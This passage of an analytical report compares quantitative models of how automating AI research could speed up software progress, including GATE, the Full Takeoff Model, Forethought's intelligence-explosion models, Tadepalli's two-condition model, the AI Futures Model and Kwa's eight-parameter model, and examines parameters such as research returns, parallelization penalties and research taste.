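Epoch AI's own model, *GATE*, came out two years later and has no researchers in it, human or artificial. The research input is annual spending, I, and an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend so as to give people the most valuable consumption over time. Software efficiency S follows

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × I^λ

and hardware follows an equation of the same form. The paper says that using dollars avoids having to track human and AI labor separately.

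The default λ is 0.14 for both software and hardware. Epoch AI started from an estimate by Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, who found an exponent of about 0.4 on human labor for the chess engine Stockfish, the software with by far the best data. Epoch AI multiplied this by 0.35 because it assumed that a 1% increase in research spending buys only about 0.35% more research labor. A tenfold budget therefore buys about 2.2 times the labor, which makes progress 1.4 times as fast. (One table in the paper gives 0.0625 as the software default and 0.14 as the bottom of the range, but these are probably swapped, since the text and the calculation of θ both use 0.14.) Users can choose any value from 0.0625 to 1.

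*GATE* derives its β values from a labor exponent, λ, of 0.4, before adjusting for spending. It takes the ratio of λ to β to be 1.25 for software, which gives β = 0.32, and 5.2 for hardware, which gives β ≈ 0.08. However, the program uses the adjusted λ of 0.14, which lowers the software ratio to 0.44. For software, the returns to research labor are therefore high enough for progress to accelerate, but the returns to research spending are far below that level.

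That is reasonable while the money pays people, who are in short supply. It makes less sense once AI does the research, because a laboratory can get more researchers by renting more chips. If doubling the budget doubled the number of AI researchers, λ would be 0.4, and a hundredfold increase in spending would make progress 6.3 times as fast. With λ at 0.14, the same increase makes progress only 1.9 times as fast. The paper acknowledges that automation will reduce the dependence on human labor, and mentions this as a reason to measure research in dollars. But λ stays constant throughout a simulation, so the model still applies a penalty for the scarcity of human researchers after AI has replaced them.

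| | Full Takeoff Model | *GATE* |
|---|---|---|
| Research input | Work by people and AIs, combined with equipment (hardware) or experiment compute (software) | Dollars |
| Default λ | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Software returns | 1.25 doublings per doubling of cumulative spending | λ/β = 1.25 for labor, 0.44 for dollars |
| Substitution between tasks | ρ = −0.5, in research and in the economy | ρ = −0.65, in the economy only |
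| Experiment compute | Limits software research | Absent |
| Thinking speed | Counts as more labor | Absent from research |

In *GATE*, the planner divides effective compute between training better AI and running it on tasks in the economy, and allocates none to experiments. AI speeds up research only by making the world richer, which leaves more money for research. Unlike in the Full Takeoff Model, better software cannot directly supply the next round of researchers, so the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion is indirect and much weaker.

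The task elasticity acts through the same indirect route. It describes how far unautomated work holds back the production of goods and services. The default ρ of −0.65 gives an elasticity of about 0.61, and users can set ρ from −5 to −0.2. Epoch AI based the default on a review of long-run elasticity estimates for whole economies, which ranged from 0.45 to 0.87. With half of all tasks automated and unlimited AI labor on them, total labor input rises by a factor of about 5.8, compared with eight at Davidson's setting.

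*GATE* also caps software efficiency, by default at 10,000 times its 2025 level. Progress slows in proportion to the share of the distance to the cap that software has covered on a logarithmic scale. A hundredfold improvement is halfway to the default cap on that scale, so progress then runs at half the pace the equation would otherwise give. More spending does not remove this slowdown. *GATE* describes the cap as highly speculative and allows values from 50 to 100,000,000 times the 2025 level.

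The paper lists the difference between serial and parallel work among its omissions, but its main example is about chips. Very large training runs, somewhere beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations, may hit limits on how fast data can move between processors that adding more processors wouldn't fix.

### The 2023 forecasts and later data

Davidson built up the forecast in stages, which show how much it depends on AI doing research. A simple calculation with only human investment gave a takeoff, from 20% to 100% automation, of about eight years. The full simulation, which includes more bottlenecks, gave about 12 years when AI did not contribute to research or the economy, and about five when it did.

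Davidson then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each parameter at random from a range between a cautious and an aggressive value. The median takeoff lasted 2.9 years, and the middle 80% of runs ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years. For tasks within AI research, the median was 4.3 years. This is longer because research is often easier to automate than the rest of the economy, so it tends to reach 20% automation earlier. The median date for full automation was 2043. Lowering the guess at the compute required from 10^36 to 10^31 operations moved the median date to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff to 1.7 years. Davidson also expected less than a year between human-level AI and superintelligence, unless people deliberately slowed down.

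Some of the inputs are now out of date. Davidson assumed that the efficiency of software for training human-level AI was doubling every 2.5 years, a deliberately cautious figure, and said that a faster rate would bring full automation forward by two to five years. *GATE* starts from growth of 70% a year, or a doubling about every 12 months. The fall in the cost of matching GPT-2, described earlier, amounts to a doubling about every nine months. The largest training run has also grown, from about 3 × 10^24 operations in Davidson's report to 5 × 10^25 in the starting values for *GATE*.

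In the simple calculation, the newer software rates shorten the time needed to cross Davidson's gap from eight years to roughly five. The gap is four factors of ten. Developers could cover one of them just by putting a larger share of the world's chips into a single training run, and would cover the other three at about 0.4 factors of ten a year, of which software provided about 0.13. The newer software rates raise that total to between 0.57 and 0.67 a year. However, developers have already used up some of the room to concentrate chips in one run. If none were left when takeoff began, they would have to cover all four factors of ten at 0.57 to 0.67 a year, which takes six or seven years. AI automation would shorten any of these times, by a factor of about 2.5 in Davidson's simulations.

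This is only a rough adjustment. Software for matching an old language model may improve faster than software for training human-level AI, which is why Davidson chose a cautious rate. A new run of the full simulation would also need current estimates for its two starting limits. In 2023 Davidson excluded any run in which AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research.

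## How do models of a software intelligence explosion treat research labor?

The Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* include spending, chips and the wider economy. The Forethought models of 2025 omit most of this. They start when AI can do every job in AI research, hold the stock of chips fixed, and track the feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software and the better software adds research labor. Because no other input grows, the forecast depends almost entirely on how much the extra research labor improves the software.

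### Does progress speed up or slow down?

Eth and Davidson (2025) start *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* with a toy model in which AI researchers write papers, and each paper makes the software a little more efficient. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing.

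Suppose instead that the second doubling needs only three papers, and each later doubling needs 1.5 times as many as the one before. The second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third about 1.1. Each doubling takes 75% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total. Software can't become infinitely efficient in eight months, so something outside the toy model would have to stop the process first.

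The tipping point comes when each doubling of software needs exactly twice as many papers as the last. Eth and Davidson describe this relationship with r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, so the tipping point is r = 1. In the toy model, r is 0.63 if the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and 1.7 if it rises by half.

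Eth and Davidson then suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, and software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. At r = 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the last, so the next three take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. The one-month starting point is a rough guess, not a calculation from λ. Software efficiency was doubling about every six months, and they thought that millions of AI researchers might cut this to a month or two. Their growth curves also leave out the parallelization penalty, so in the toy model twice as many researchers write papers exactly twice as fast.

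Progress can also be very fast without an explosion. With a first doubling of three days and r = 0.9, software would double 30 times in the first year, which they count as about five years of progress at the recent rate. Progress would then slow to about a year and a half's worth in the second year.

### Why data on r do not reveal λ

Dividing both sides of the idea production function by A gives the growth rate of software:

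growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Suppose software has improved by a steady percentage each year while research effort has also grown steadily. The growth rate on the left is constant, so the benefit of extra research must have exactly offset the growing difficulty. If g_A and g_R are the growth rates of software and research input, then λ × g_R = β × g_A, and so

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

This makes r fairly easy to estimate. If a field's research staff doubles every year and its software efficiency doubles every eight months, r is 1.5. But the two growth rates give only the ratio of λ to β. An r of 1.5 fits a field where extra researchers are nearly as useful as the first ones but problems get harder quickly (λ = 0.9, β = 0.6). It fits equally well if researchers often duplicate each other's work but problems get harder slowly (λ = 0.3, β = 0.2).

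An economist can tell the two cases apart only when something breaks the steady growth, such as a sudden burst of hiring. Doubling the staff overnight would raise the pace by 87% in the first case and 23% in the second. Such clear cases are rare, and Erdil and colleagues report that measures of research input often fit the data no better than assuming λ = 0. Full automation of AI research would itself be an enormous break in steady growth, and a forecaster who knew only r would lack λ, the parameter that matters most at that moment.

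For a given r, λ still determines both the initial jump in the pace of progress and how quickly the pace changes afterward. Having N times as many researchers initially multiplies the pace by N^λ. Each doubling of software then multiplies it by 2^(λ−β), or 2^(λ(1 − 1/r)).

| | λ = 0.9, β = 0.6 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Jump in pace from 100 times as many researchers | 63 times | 4 times |
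| Further rise in pace with each doubling of software | 23% | 7% |

A heavier parallelization penalty (a lower λ) makes both slowdowns and explosions more gradual. In Eth and Davidson's example with r = 0.7, setting λ to 0.6 makes each doubling take 20% longer than the last instead of 35%. With r = 3, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last instead of 63%. With r fixed, λ changes how quickly doubling times lengthen or shorten, but it cannot turn a slowdown into an explosion.

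### Estimates of r

Most published estimates divide progress in some kind of software by growth in the number of people working on it, or fit a roughly equivalent equation. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of papers in a field to measure research effort. They also tried a method based on OpenAI alone. From late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight, OpenAI's research input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than software efficiency, which grew roughly threefold a year.

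| Field | Source | r | Range | Measure of research input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Work on the chess engine Stockfish |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Authors publishing on vision and deep learning |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Papers |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Papers |
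| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 0.96 | not given | OpenAI's staff and computing power |
| Mainly language models | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Staff at leading AI companies |

(The ranges are 90% or 95% intervals. The 0.96 follows from Ho and Whitfill's growth rates.)

Central estimates of r for other kinds of software range from 1.1, for linear programming, to 3.5, for programs that solve logic puzzles called Boolean satisfiability problems. Eth and Davidson's rough estimate for algorithms in general is about 4, because the typical algorithm's efficiency improved by 28% a year while the number of US programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. These fields are less like modern AI than computer vision is.

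Counting papers misses research that spills over from other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a technique from computer vision that is now used in language models. Counting only OpenAI's resources also leaves out the academic work its researchers build on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly, so including them would raise r. The output data are weak too, because they give only an average growth rate over many years, which would not show a recent speedup.

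Holding chips fixed lowers r, because some past progress came from running more experiments. If labor and experiment compute combine in a Cobb-Douglas function, and compute has two-thirds of the weight, r falls to a third of its value. All of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates then fall below 1. Eth and Davidson started with a best guess of 1 to 4, counting gains in both AI capabilities and efficiency, and lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 for fixed chips.

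### From 30 fast copies to an initial speedup

Davidson and Houlden go a step further and simulate how fast and how far the explosion would go. They combine labor and experiment compute in a Cobb-Douglas function and raise the result to the power λ. Labor has a weight α (alpha) of 0.5, and λ is 0.6, a value for which they know of no good evidence. With compute fixed, multiplying the number of researchers by N multiplies the pace of progress by N^(λα), or N^0.3. They call this combined exponent p. Their r also includes α, the discount for fixed compute, so it equals λα/β rather than λ/β. Their central value for β is 0.25, which makes r 1.2.

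At the start of the simulation, Davidson and Houlden treat the gains in numbers and in speed separately:

- Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8.
- Having each of them think 30 times as fast multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5.

Speed and parallel labor together give a speedup of about 15. The parallelization penalty doesn't apply to gains in speed, but the compute discount does, because faster researchers still share the same chips for experiments. If the exponent of 0.3 applied to all 900 researchers' worth of labor, the speedup would be only 7.7, so treating speed separately roughly doubles the estimate.

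Davidson and Houlden compare the figure of 15 with several other estimates, but don't use it in the simulation. Five AI researchers asked directly about this scenario estimated that overall AI progress would be two to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of five. If software accounts for half of progress, that average implies a tenfold speedup in software. When the researchers estimated each source of gain separately, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the software speedup came to 28. In another survey, the typical answer was that researchers would slow down by 40% with a tenth of the computing power, which implies a speedup of 21 under some further assumptions.

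Davidson and Houlden then choose a median of eight and a range of two to 32, deliberately below most of these estimates, because weaker AI systems would already have sped up research and made the easiest discoveries before full automation. That would leave less for later systems to gain.

After the initial jump, the simulation does not track thinking speed separately from the number of copies. The two differ only in how they count toward a "doubling of software", which means any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many copies. By this definition, doubling every AI researcher's thinking speed is as useful as running about 3.2 times as many copies (2^(1/0.6)), so it counts as about 1.7 doublings.

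The simulation also understates how much λ matters. Davidson and Houlden draw the initial speedup and p independently, although both depend on λ. A run with a very heavy parallelization penalty is therefore as likely as any other to start with a 32-fold speedup. They describe p as less important than the other parameters, which is true of the role p plays in the simulation, but λ should also affect the size of the initial speedup.

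### Adjusting r for a world with fixed chips

To get from published data to a median r of 1.2, Davidson and Houlden start with the estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and make five adjustments:

| Adjustment | r afterward |
|---|---|
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Techniques applied after the main training run bring further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
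| Researchers no longer get larger machines to design new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Research gets harder as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The first two adjustments nearly triple the estimate, and the other three then cut the result by 70%. Each adjustment is plausible, but modest changes to any of them would move r across the threshold of 1. The range for r, 0.4 to 3.6, reflects this sensitivity and implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first.

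The third adjustment is smaller than their own equation implies. If experiment compute had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, stopping its growth would halve r, because compute has half the weight. They reduce r by only a quarter. They argue that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with a laboratory's computing power, so it can't run many more experiments of that size than before. On that view, growth in computing power contributed less to past progress than the total increase suggests.

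### How far and how fast the simulated explosion goes

Software can't improve forever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate the remaining room for improvement by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning. If training the first fully automated researchers takes 10^28, software could become 10,000 times more efficient before it matched a human learner. They give a range of 100 to a million times.

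Human learning is probably far from the limit too. They estimate that a brain has about 10^14 synapses but receives only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, much less than AI developers would use to train a network of that size. Better teaching material, better learning algorithms and direct communication between AI systems might allow further gains. They put the limit six to 16 factors of ten above the starting point, or six to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate, but acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. In the simulation, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit.

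With every parameter at its median, the explosion is mild, and most of the gain comes from the initial jump in research labor, with little from the feedback loop. Progress starts at eight times its old pace, but r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit. The pace peaks about 15% above that starting pace and then declines. Software doubles about 25 times in the first year, compared with four times a year before. That equals six years of software progress at the old pace, or three years of overall AI progress, because better software had provided only half of the total.

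Other parameter values produce much more dramatic runs:

| Progress, at the recent overall rate | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% of runs | 41% of runs |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% of runs | 12% of runs |

Fitting ten years of progress into one generally requires that the limit on software be distant and that r stay high until software gets close to that limit. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before and might be more than ten times as fast. They do not expect it to be 30 times as fast without a new approach to AI.

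They also tested two changes to the model. In one, developers use part of each software gain to shorten training runs, so that retraining doesn't delay research. This hardly affects the results, because some of the gains used to shorten runs while progress accelerates are recovered when it slows and runs lengthen. In the other, AI's contribution to research builds up over five years, as computing power grows, instead of arriving all at once. The share of simulations with ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%, probably because this version starts earlier, with a higher r and more room for improvement.

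Apart from that five-year buildup, computing power stays constant in all of these runs. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* instead covers the case where the feedback loop is too weak for an explosion but computing power keeps growing after automation.

### Two conditions instead of one

The Forethought models convert every software improvement into an equivalent number of AI researchers. Tadepalli objects that more copies of an AI cannot make up for tasks that AI cannot do, and tracks capability and efficiency separately. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much useful work AI gets out of each chip on those tasks, and it includes doing the same task better.

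Tadepalli's model assumes that research tasks substitute poorly for one another, so too little automation can limit the gains from more AI labor, and vice versa. It takes the elasticity between tasks from *GATE*, so, as in that model, unlimited AI labor on half the tasks raises the total input only about sixfold. If AI can do nearly everything but a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and only enough chips to do the work of 10,000 people, it gets at most 11,000 researchers' worth of work. Automating more tasks doesn't raise that limit, because it spreads the same AI labor over more tasks.

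A software intelligence explosion therefore requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

Here η (eta) is the percentage rise in efficiency from a 1% improvement in AI technology, μ (mu) is the percentage fall in the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ is the elasticity between tasks. The slower of the two eventually determines the pace. Under steady growth, λ and β cancel out again. Efficiency returns then equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Capability returns equal the rate at which the human-only share shrinks, divided by (1 − σ) times the growth rate of research input.

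To estimate efficiency gains, Tadepalli combines four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance has fallen. Half the weight goes to the cost of running language models that reach a given score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined, the estimates suggest that efficiency improved 2.5-fold per year. Staff at leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold per year, so efficiency returns are 1.07, barely above the threshold.

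Capability is harder to measure because nobody has published a full list of research tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli uses the time horizon reported by METR, an organization that evaluates AI. A time horizon of one hour means that AI succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The time horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The model converts longer horizons into automated work using an estimate of how much research time goes into tasks of each length. The baseline estimate implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans, which gives capability returns of 3.45.

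The 60% figure is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, the longest of which took 18.5 hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour lowers the figure to about 30%. Tadepalli therefore ran 200,000 simulations, drawing all six inputs from plausible ranges.

| | Baseline | Median of draws | 95% interval | Draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
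| Capability returns | 3.45 | 2.01 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.99 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

Both conditions hold in 49% of draws. Only the capability condition holds in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on ranges chosen to span the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is firmer, because efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of draws.

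Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the variance in whether a draw produces an explosion. Uncertainty about the other five inputs together accounts for 24%, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produces an explosion, compared with 85% of the fastest fifth. The four estimates underlying this rate range from about 9% a year, for improvements that help equally at any scale of computing, to more than threefold a year, for the cost of running models.

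The data also come from different periods. Staff growth mostly covers the time since late 2022, while the main efficiency estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025. The model leaves out the compute used for experiments. Based on Whitfill and Wu's data, that compute could be anything from a minor constraint to a decisive one. AI research also never becomes fully automated in the model, so the model describes the period leading up to Davidson and Houlden's starting point rather than what follows. Once AI can do every research task, the capability condition no longer matters. The efficiency condition holds in 56% of draws, close to Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance that progress accelerates, but the two estimates rely partly on the same computer-vision data.

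Because λ cancels out, Tadepalli's results address whether progress accelerates but don't give a takeoff time. If efficiency returns of 1.07 are the limiting factor, each doubling of efficiency would raise the pace of progress by about 3% when λ is 0.6 and by less than 1% when λ is 0.2.

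## How does the AI Futures Model separate coding, experiments and research taste?

Davidson and Houlden convert every improvement in AI researchers into an equivalent number of extra copies. The AI Futures Project considers this an unnatural unit, and its model distinguishes between improvements in different parts of research. Researchers write code, run experiments and decide which experiments are worth running, and a laboratory can have plenty of one kind of work but too little of another.

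### Simulating one experiment at a time

The group is best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. *Pseudocode for the model*, an undated working document by the same authors, sets out step by step a draft simulation that follows individual experiments. The program starts with a pool of 10,000 possible experiments. For each one, it draws random values for the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency and for the time needed to design the experiment, design the software, write the code, run the experiment and analyze the results. Ten research teams represent the whole company. Each team prepares one experiment at a time but can have up to three running. Each finished experiment improves the company's AI, which then speeds up the human steps of later experiments.

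Faster workers don't shorten an experiment's running time, although better monitoring can. Suppose an experiment takes five weeks of work and then runs on chips for three weeks. A team at normal speed finishes one every five weeks, because it can prepare the next while the last one runs. At 30 times normal speed, the work takes just over a day, so each experiment takes about 22 days from start to finish instead of 56, a speedup of 2.5. If three experiments are always running, the team finishes about one a week, five times as many as before. Speeding up the workers further would make almost no difference, because the team would still be waiting for its chips.

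In the simulation, a team with a research taste of 10 looks at ten random experiments and picks the one with the largest gain per week of work. Better taste therefore helps even when a team can't run more experiments.

This detail required many made-up numbers. The constants were chosen to make a typical run without automation look reasonable, and the amount that each AI improvement speeds up each step was set by hand. The limit of three experiments running at once stays fixed, although the document notes that it should probably rise over time.

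The takeoff forecast published with *AI 2027* was coarser. It estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time with a multiplier for AI's help. The companion forecast of when takeoff would begin had a more basic flaw. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), that forecast implicitly set β to zero, so AI that doubled the speed of research would double the growth rate of software forever.

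The new model corrected this in December 2025. With median parameters, it predicted a "superhuman coder" in December 2031, while the old one had predicted January 2027. About two of the five years came from smaller effects of early automation, partly because of the β problem and partly because of a bug. Including experiment compute added roughly another year, slower projected growth in chips and staff added one more, and new parameter estimates added another.

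### From coders to coding labor

The AI Futures Model no longer follows individual experiments. It starts with the coding tasks that research requires and adds up the human and AI labor on each:

labor on a task = human coders + η × compute running AI coders

Here η (eta) is the amount of coding AI does per unit of compute on that task. It is zero until effective compute is high enough for AI to do the task, and then it rises as a power of effective compute. The share of tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which by default levels off at 105% so that AI eventually reaches 100% instead of only approaching it.

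The program assigns people and AI compute to tasks as efficiently as it can, and combines the work on those tasks with a CES function. The function's ρ is −2, an elasticity of substitution of one third, so extra work on one task only weakly makes up for a shortage on another. If half the tasks are automated and have unlimited AI labor, total coding labor rises to 2.8 times its original level. With the Full Takeoff Model's ρ of −0.5, it would rise to 8 times that level.

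The AI Futures Model assigns fixed percentages of a company's chips to AI coders, experiments and training, rather than calculating the best split. The developers had trouble defining the best split because a company that wanted the most effective compute by the end of the year would put every chip into experiments and then, at some point, switch them all to training.

Next comes the parallelization penalty. The model raises total coding labor to a power of about 0.5:

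serial coding labor = (total coding labor)^0.5

The AI Futures Project calls the factor by which AI multiplies total coding labor the parallel uplift, and the square root of that factor the serial uplift. In the December version, AI help at the start of 2026 was equivalent to having 1.8 times as many coders, which is a serial uplift of 1.3. The distinction matters when forecasters use staff surveys, because a programmer who reports being "twice as productive" might mean a parallel uplift of two, equivalent to coding 1.4 times as fast, or a serial uplift of two, equivalent to having four times as many coders.

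### From coding labor to experiments

Serial coding labor L and experiment compute E then determine experiment throughput, X, which is roughly how much useful experimentation the company gets done:

X = [γ × (E^0.65)^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = −0.155

The exponent of 0.65 represents diminishing returns to compute, so a tenfold increase in chips has the effect of about a 4.5-fold increase. A ρ of −0.155 gives an elasticity of substitution of about 0.87, which makes labor and compute slight complements. With compute fixed, adding labor can therefore raise throughput only up to a limit.

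The weight γ determines that limit. The value of γ depends on the units for labor and compute, so the limit is easier to interpret. The developers' 90% interval for the speed of research with unlimited coding labor is 2 to 201 times the present pace, with a midpoint of about 20 on a logarithmic scale. If today's labor and compute are both set to 1, a limit of 20 corresponds to γ = 0.63.

Suppose a company gets a hundred times as much parallel coding labor and no more chips. Serial coding labor rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10. Raising that to the power −0.155 gives 0.70, so the expression in brackets is 0.63 + 0.37 × 0.70, or about 0.89. Raising 0.89 to the power 1/(−0.155) gives a throughput of about 2.1, so the company gets about twice the experimental progress.

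| Rise in parallel coding labor | Rise in serial coding labor | Throughput, if the limit is 2 | Throughput, if the limit is 20 | Throughput, if the limit is 201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 10 times | 1.2 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 times | 100 times | 1.4 | 3.9 | 8.8 |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 1.6 | 6.1 | 19 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 20 | 201 |

With a limit of 20, even a millionfold increase in coders raises throughput to less than a third of the limit. Reaching a throughput of 10 would take nearly two billion times as many coders. In practice, the square root and the weak substitution restrict the gains from adding coders long before the limit does. Adding experiment compute helps more. A hundredfold increase in compute with no extra coders raises throughput 5.6-fold, and a hundredfold increase in both raises it about 15-fold.

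Like the Full Takeoff Model, these equations have no separate term for thinking speed, so faster coders and more coders both go through the square root. The superhuman coder of *AI 2027* has the same 30 copies and 30-fold speed as Davidson and Houlden's scenario, with each copy as able as the project's best coder. The formula therefore counts it as a 30-fold serial gain, not the 164-fold gain that comes from applying the exponent only to the copies. Experiment compute shrinks the difference, though. With a limit of 20, throughput rises 2.9-fold in one case and 4.3-fold in the other, so a 5.5-fold disagreement about serial labor becomes a 1.5-fold disagreement about research. (These figures leave out the gain in ability.)

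The December equations also leave out how long each experiment takes to run. In the earlier simulation, a team had to wait three weeks for a three-week run to finish, whereas in the new formula scarce chips limit only the amount of experimentation.

### Research taste

Throughput measures how much experimenting a company does, but not whether the experiments were worth doing. The model therefore multiplies throughput by research taste, T, to get research effort, which goes into the idea production function from the first section:

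rate of progress = T × X × A^(1−β)

T multiplies the whole of X, so neither the parallelization penalty nor the limit on throughput applies to it. Doubling taste doubles research effort, however many coders the company has. The reasoning is that a better-chosen experiment yields more from the same chips, and choosing it takes no additional experiments or coders.

The model assumes that research taste is lognormally distributed among human researchers. The median researcher has a taste of 1. A researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 standard deviations higher, has a taste of 3.7, which means they get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment. Each standard deviation therefore multiplies taste by about 1.5. AI taste rises by a fixed number of standard deviations each time effective compute doubles, so each doubling multiplies its value by the same factor. AI replaces the researchers whose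 taste it exceeds, and the company's taste is the average across the remaining humans and the AIs that replaced the others. This average rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers and quickly once AI has surpassed nearly everyone.

If AI with a research taste of 3.7 replaced all human researchers, average taste would rise about 3.4-fold. To get the same gain from coding labor alone, with a limit of 20, the company would need about 3,200 times as many coders. The AI Futures Project calls AI with the taste of the top human researcher a Superhuman AI Researcher, and treats its arrival as the point where human researchers become obsolete.

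Better research taste speeds up software progress, which in turn improves taste. Let m be the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With chips and coding labor fixed, taste (T) rises in proportion to A^m, where A is the level of software, so software's growth rate is proportional to A^(m−β). Growth accelerates if m exceeds β, which the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. The ratio m/β determines whether growth accelerates, as r does in the Forethought models, but it contains no λ.

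In the median case, with parameters set by Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, each doubling of research speed through the taste loop would take 20% longer than the last. The equations give the ratio of successive doubling times as 2^(β/m − 1), so m is about 0.79 times β. Taste would have to improve about a quarter faster to reach the threshold, m = β, beyond which each doubling is shorter than the last. It reaches that threshold in 38% of simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes at most about 70% as long as the one before, which requires m to be at least about twice β. That acceleration is at least as fast as in *AI 2027*'s median case.

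Nearly all of the fastest takeoffs come from runs with a taste-only singularity, because extra coding labor has diminishing returns while chips are scarce. Slower takeoffs can happen without one, because the company's supply of chips keeps growing in the model.

A commenter on the model questioned whether taste can improve so independently of experiments. On this view, taste consists of rules of thumb learned from past experiments, which become less reliable as research moves into unfamiliar territory. Researchers who think faster can plan for longer, but further planning soon helps much less until they see new results. If that is right, a shortage of chips would also slow the growth of taste, and multiplying T by X would overstate how much a company could gain by choosing experiments better. The model doesn't represent this limit because it makes taste depend on effective compute.

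### Where the values come from

AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its values are based on data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. The values in the throughput formula come from estimates of how human researchers would fare with ten times the compute, a tenth of it, or unlimited coding labor. Except for unlimited coding labor, these are fairly modest changes to today's laboratories, but the model then applies the formula to a company with vastly more labor. Lifland has explained that ρ is slightly negative because, at ρ = 0, a fixed staff with unlimited compute would make unlimited progress, which seemed implausible. The plausible range for ρ still includes zero. Estimates from company data, which the next section covers, vary far more widely.

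The estimate of how fast AI taste improves has a slightly firmer basis, because the developers looked at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on various other measures. To estimate the gap between good and excellent researchers, they surveyed 12 people. The answers suggested that each additional standard deviation of taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about the same factor across the upper half of the human range. By the same rule, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would choose experiments about 50 times as valuable as the median researcher's, but no survey of human researchers can establish that. The model reduces the gains as taste approaches an assumed upper limit.

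The model also simplifies by averaging research taste across the company. The best few researchers probably have influence out of proportion to their number, because they set the direction for everyone else. The developers had planned to try an alternative to the simple average but ran out of time.

They also agreed with a reader who suggested that AI researchers might coordinate better than people and so face smaller parallelization penalties. They said that human and AI labor would ideally at least have different penalties. The model instead applies the same exponent of about 0.5 to a company of human programmers and a company of AI copies. With an exponent of 0.7 for the copies, a hundred times the coding labor would give a 25-fold serial gain instead of a tenfold one, and throughput would rise 2.8-fold instead of 2.1-fold, again with a limit of 20.

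### A model with eight parameters

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and Thomas Kwa thought that a much smaller model could capture the main effects. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which Kwa wrote, has eight. In this report's notation, its main equation is

rate of progress = (L / (1 − f))^a × C^ζ × A^(1−β)

L is human labor, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. As in the Full Takeoff Model, people move to the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 99% of the tasks multiplies effective labor by 100. Kwa assumes that AI does the automated tasks so fast that they never cause a delay, and that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. The exponent a reflects both diminishing returns to labor and labor's importance relative to compute.

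Kwa gives labor between 12% and 35% of the combined weight and sets a + ζ between 0.8 and 1, which puts a at about 0.2. A hundredfold increase in labor then makes research about 2.6 times as fast, close to the 2.1 calculated above for the AI Futures Model. The models differ more for larger increases. A millionfold increase in labor makes research about 19 times as fast in Kwa's model, compared with 6 times in the AI Futures Model, because Kwa's model combines labor and compute in a Cobb-Douglas function, which puts no ceiling on throughput.

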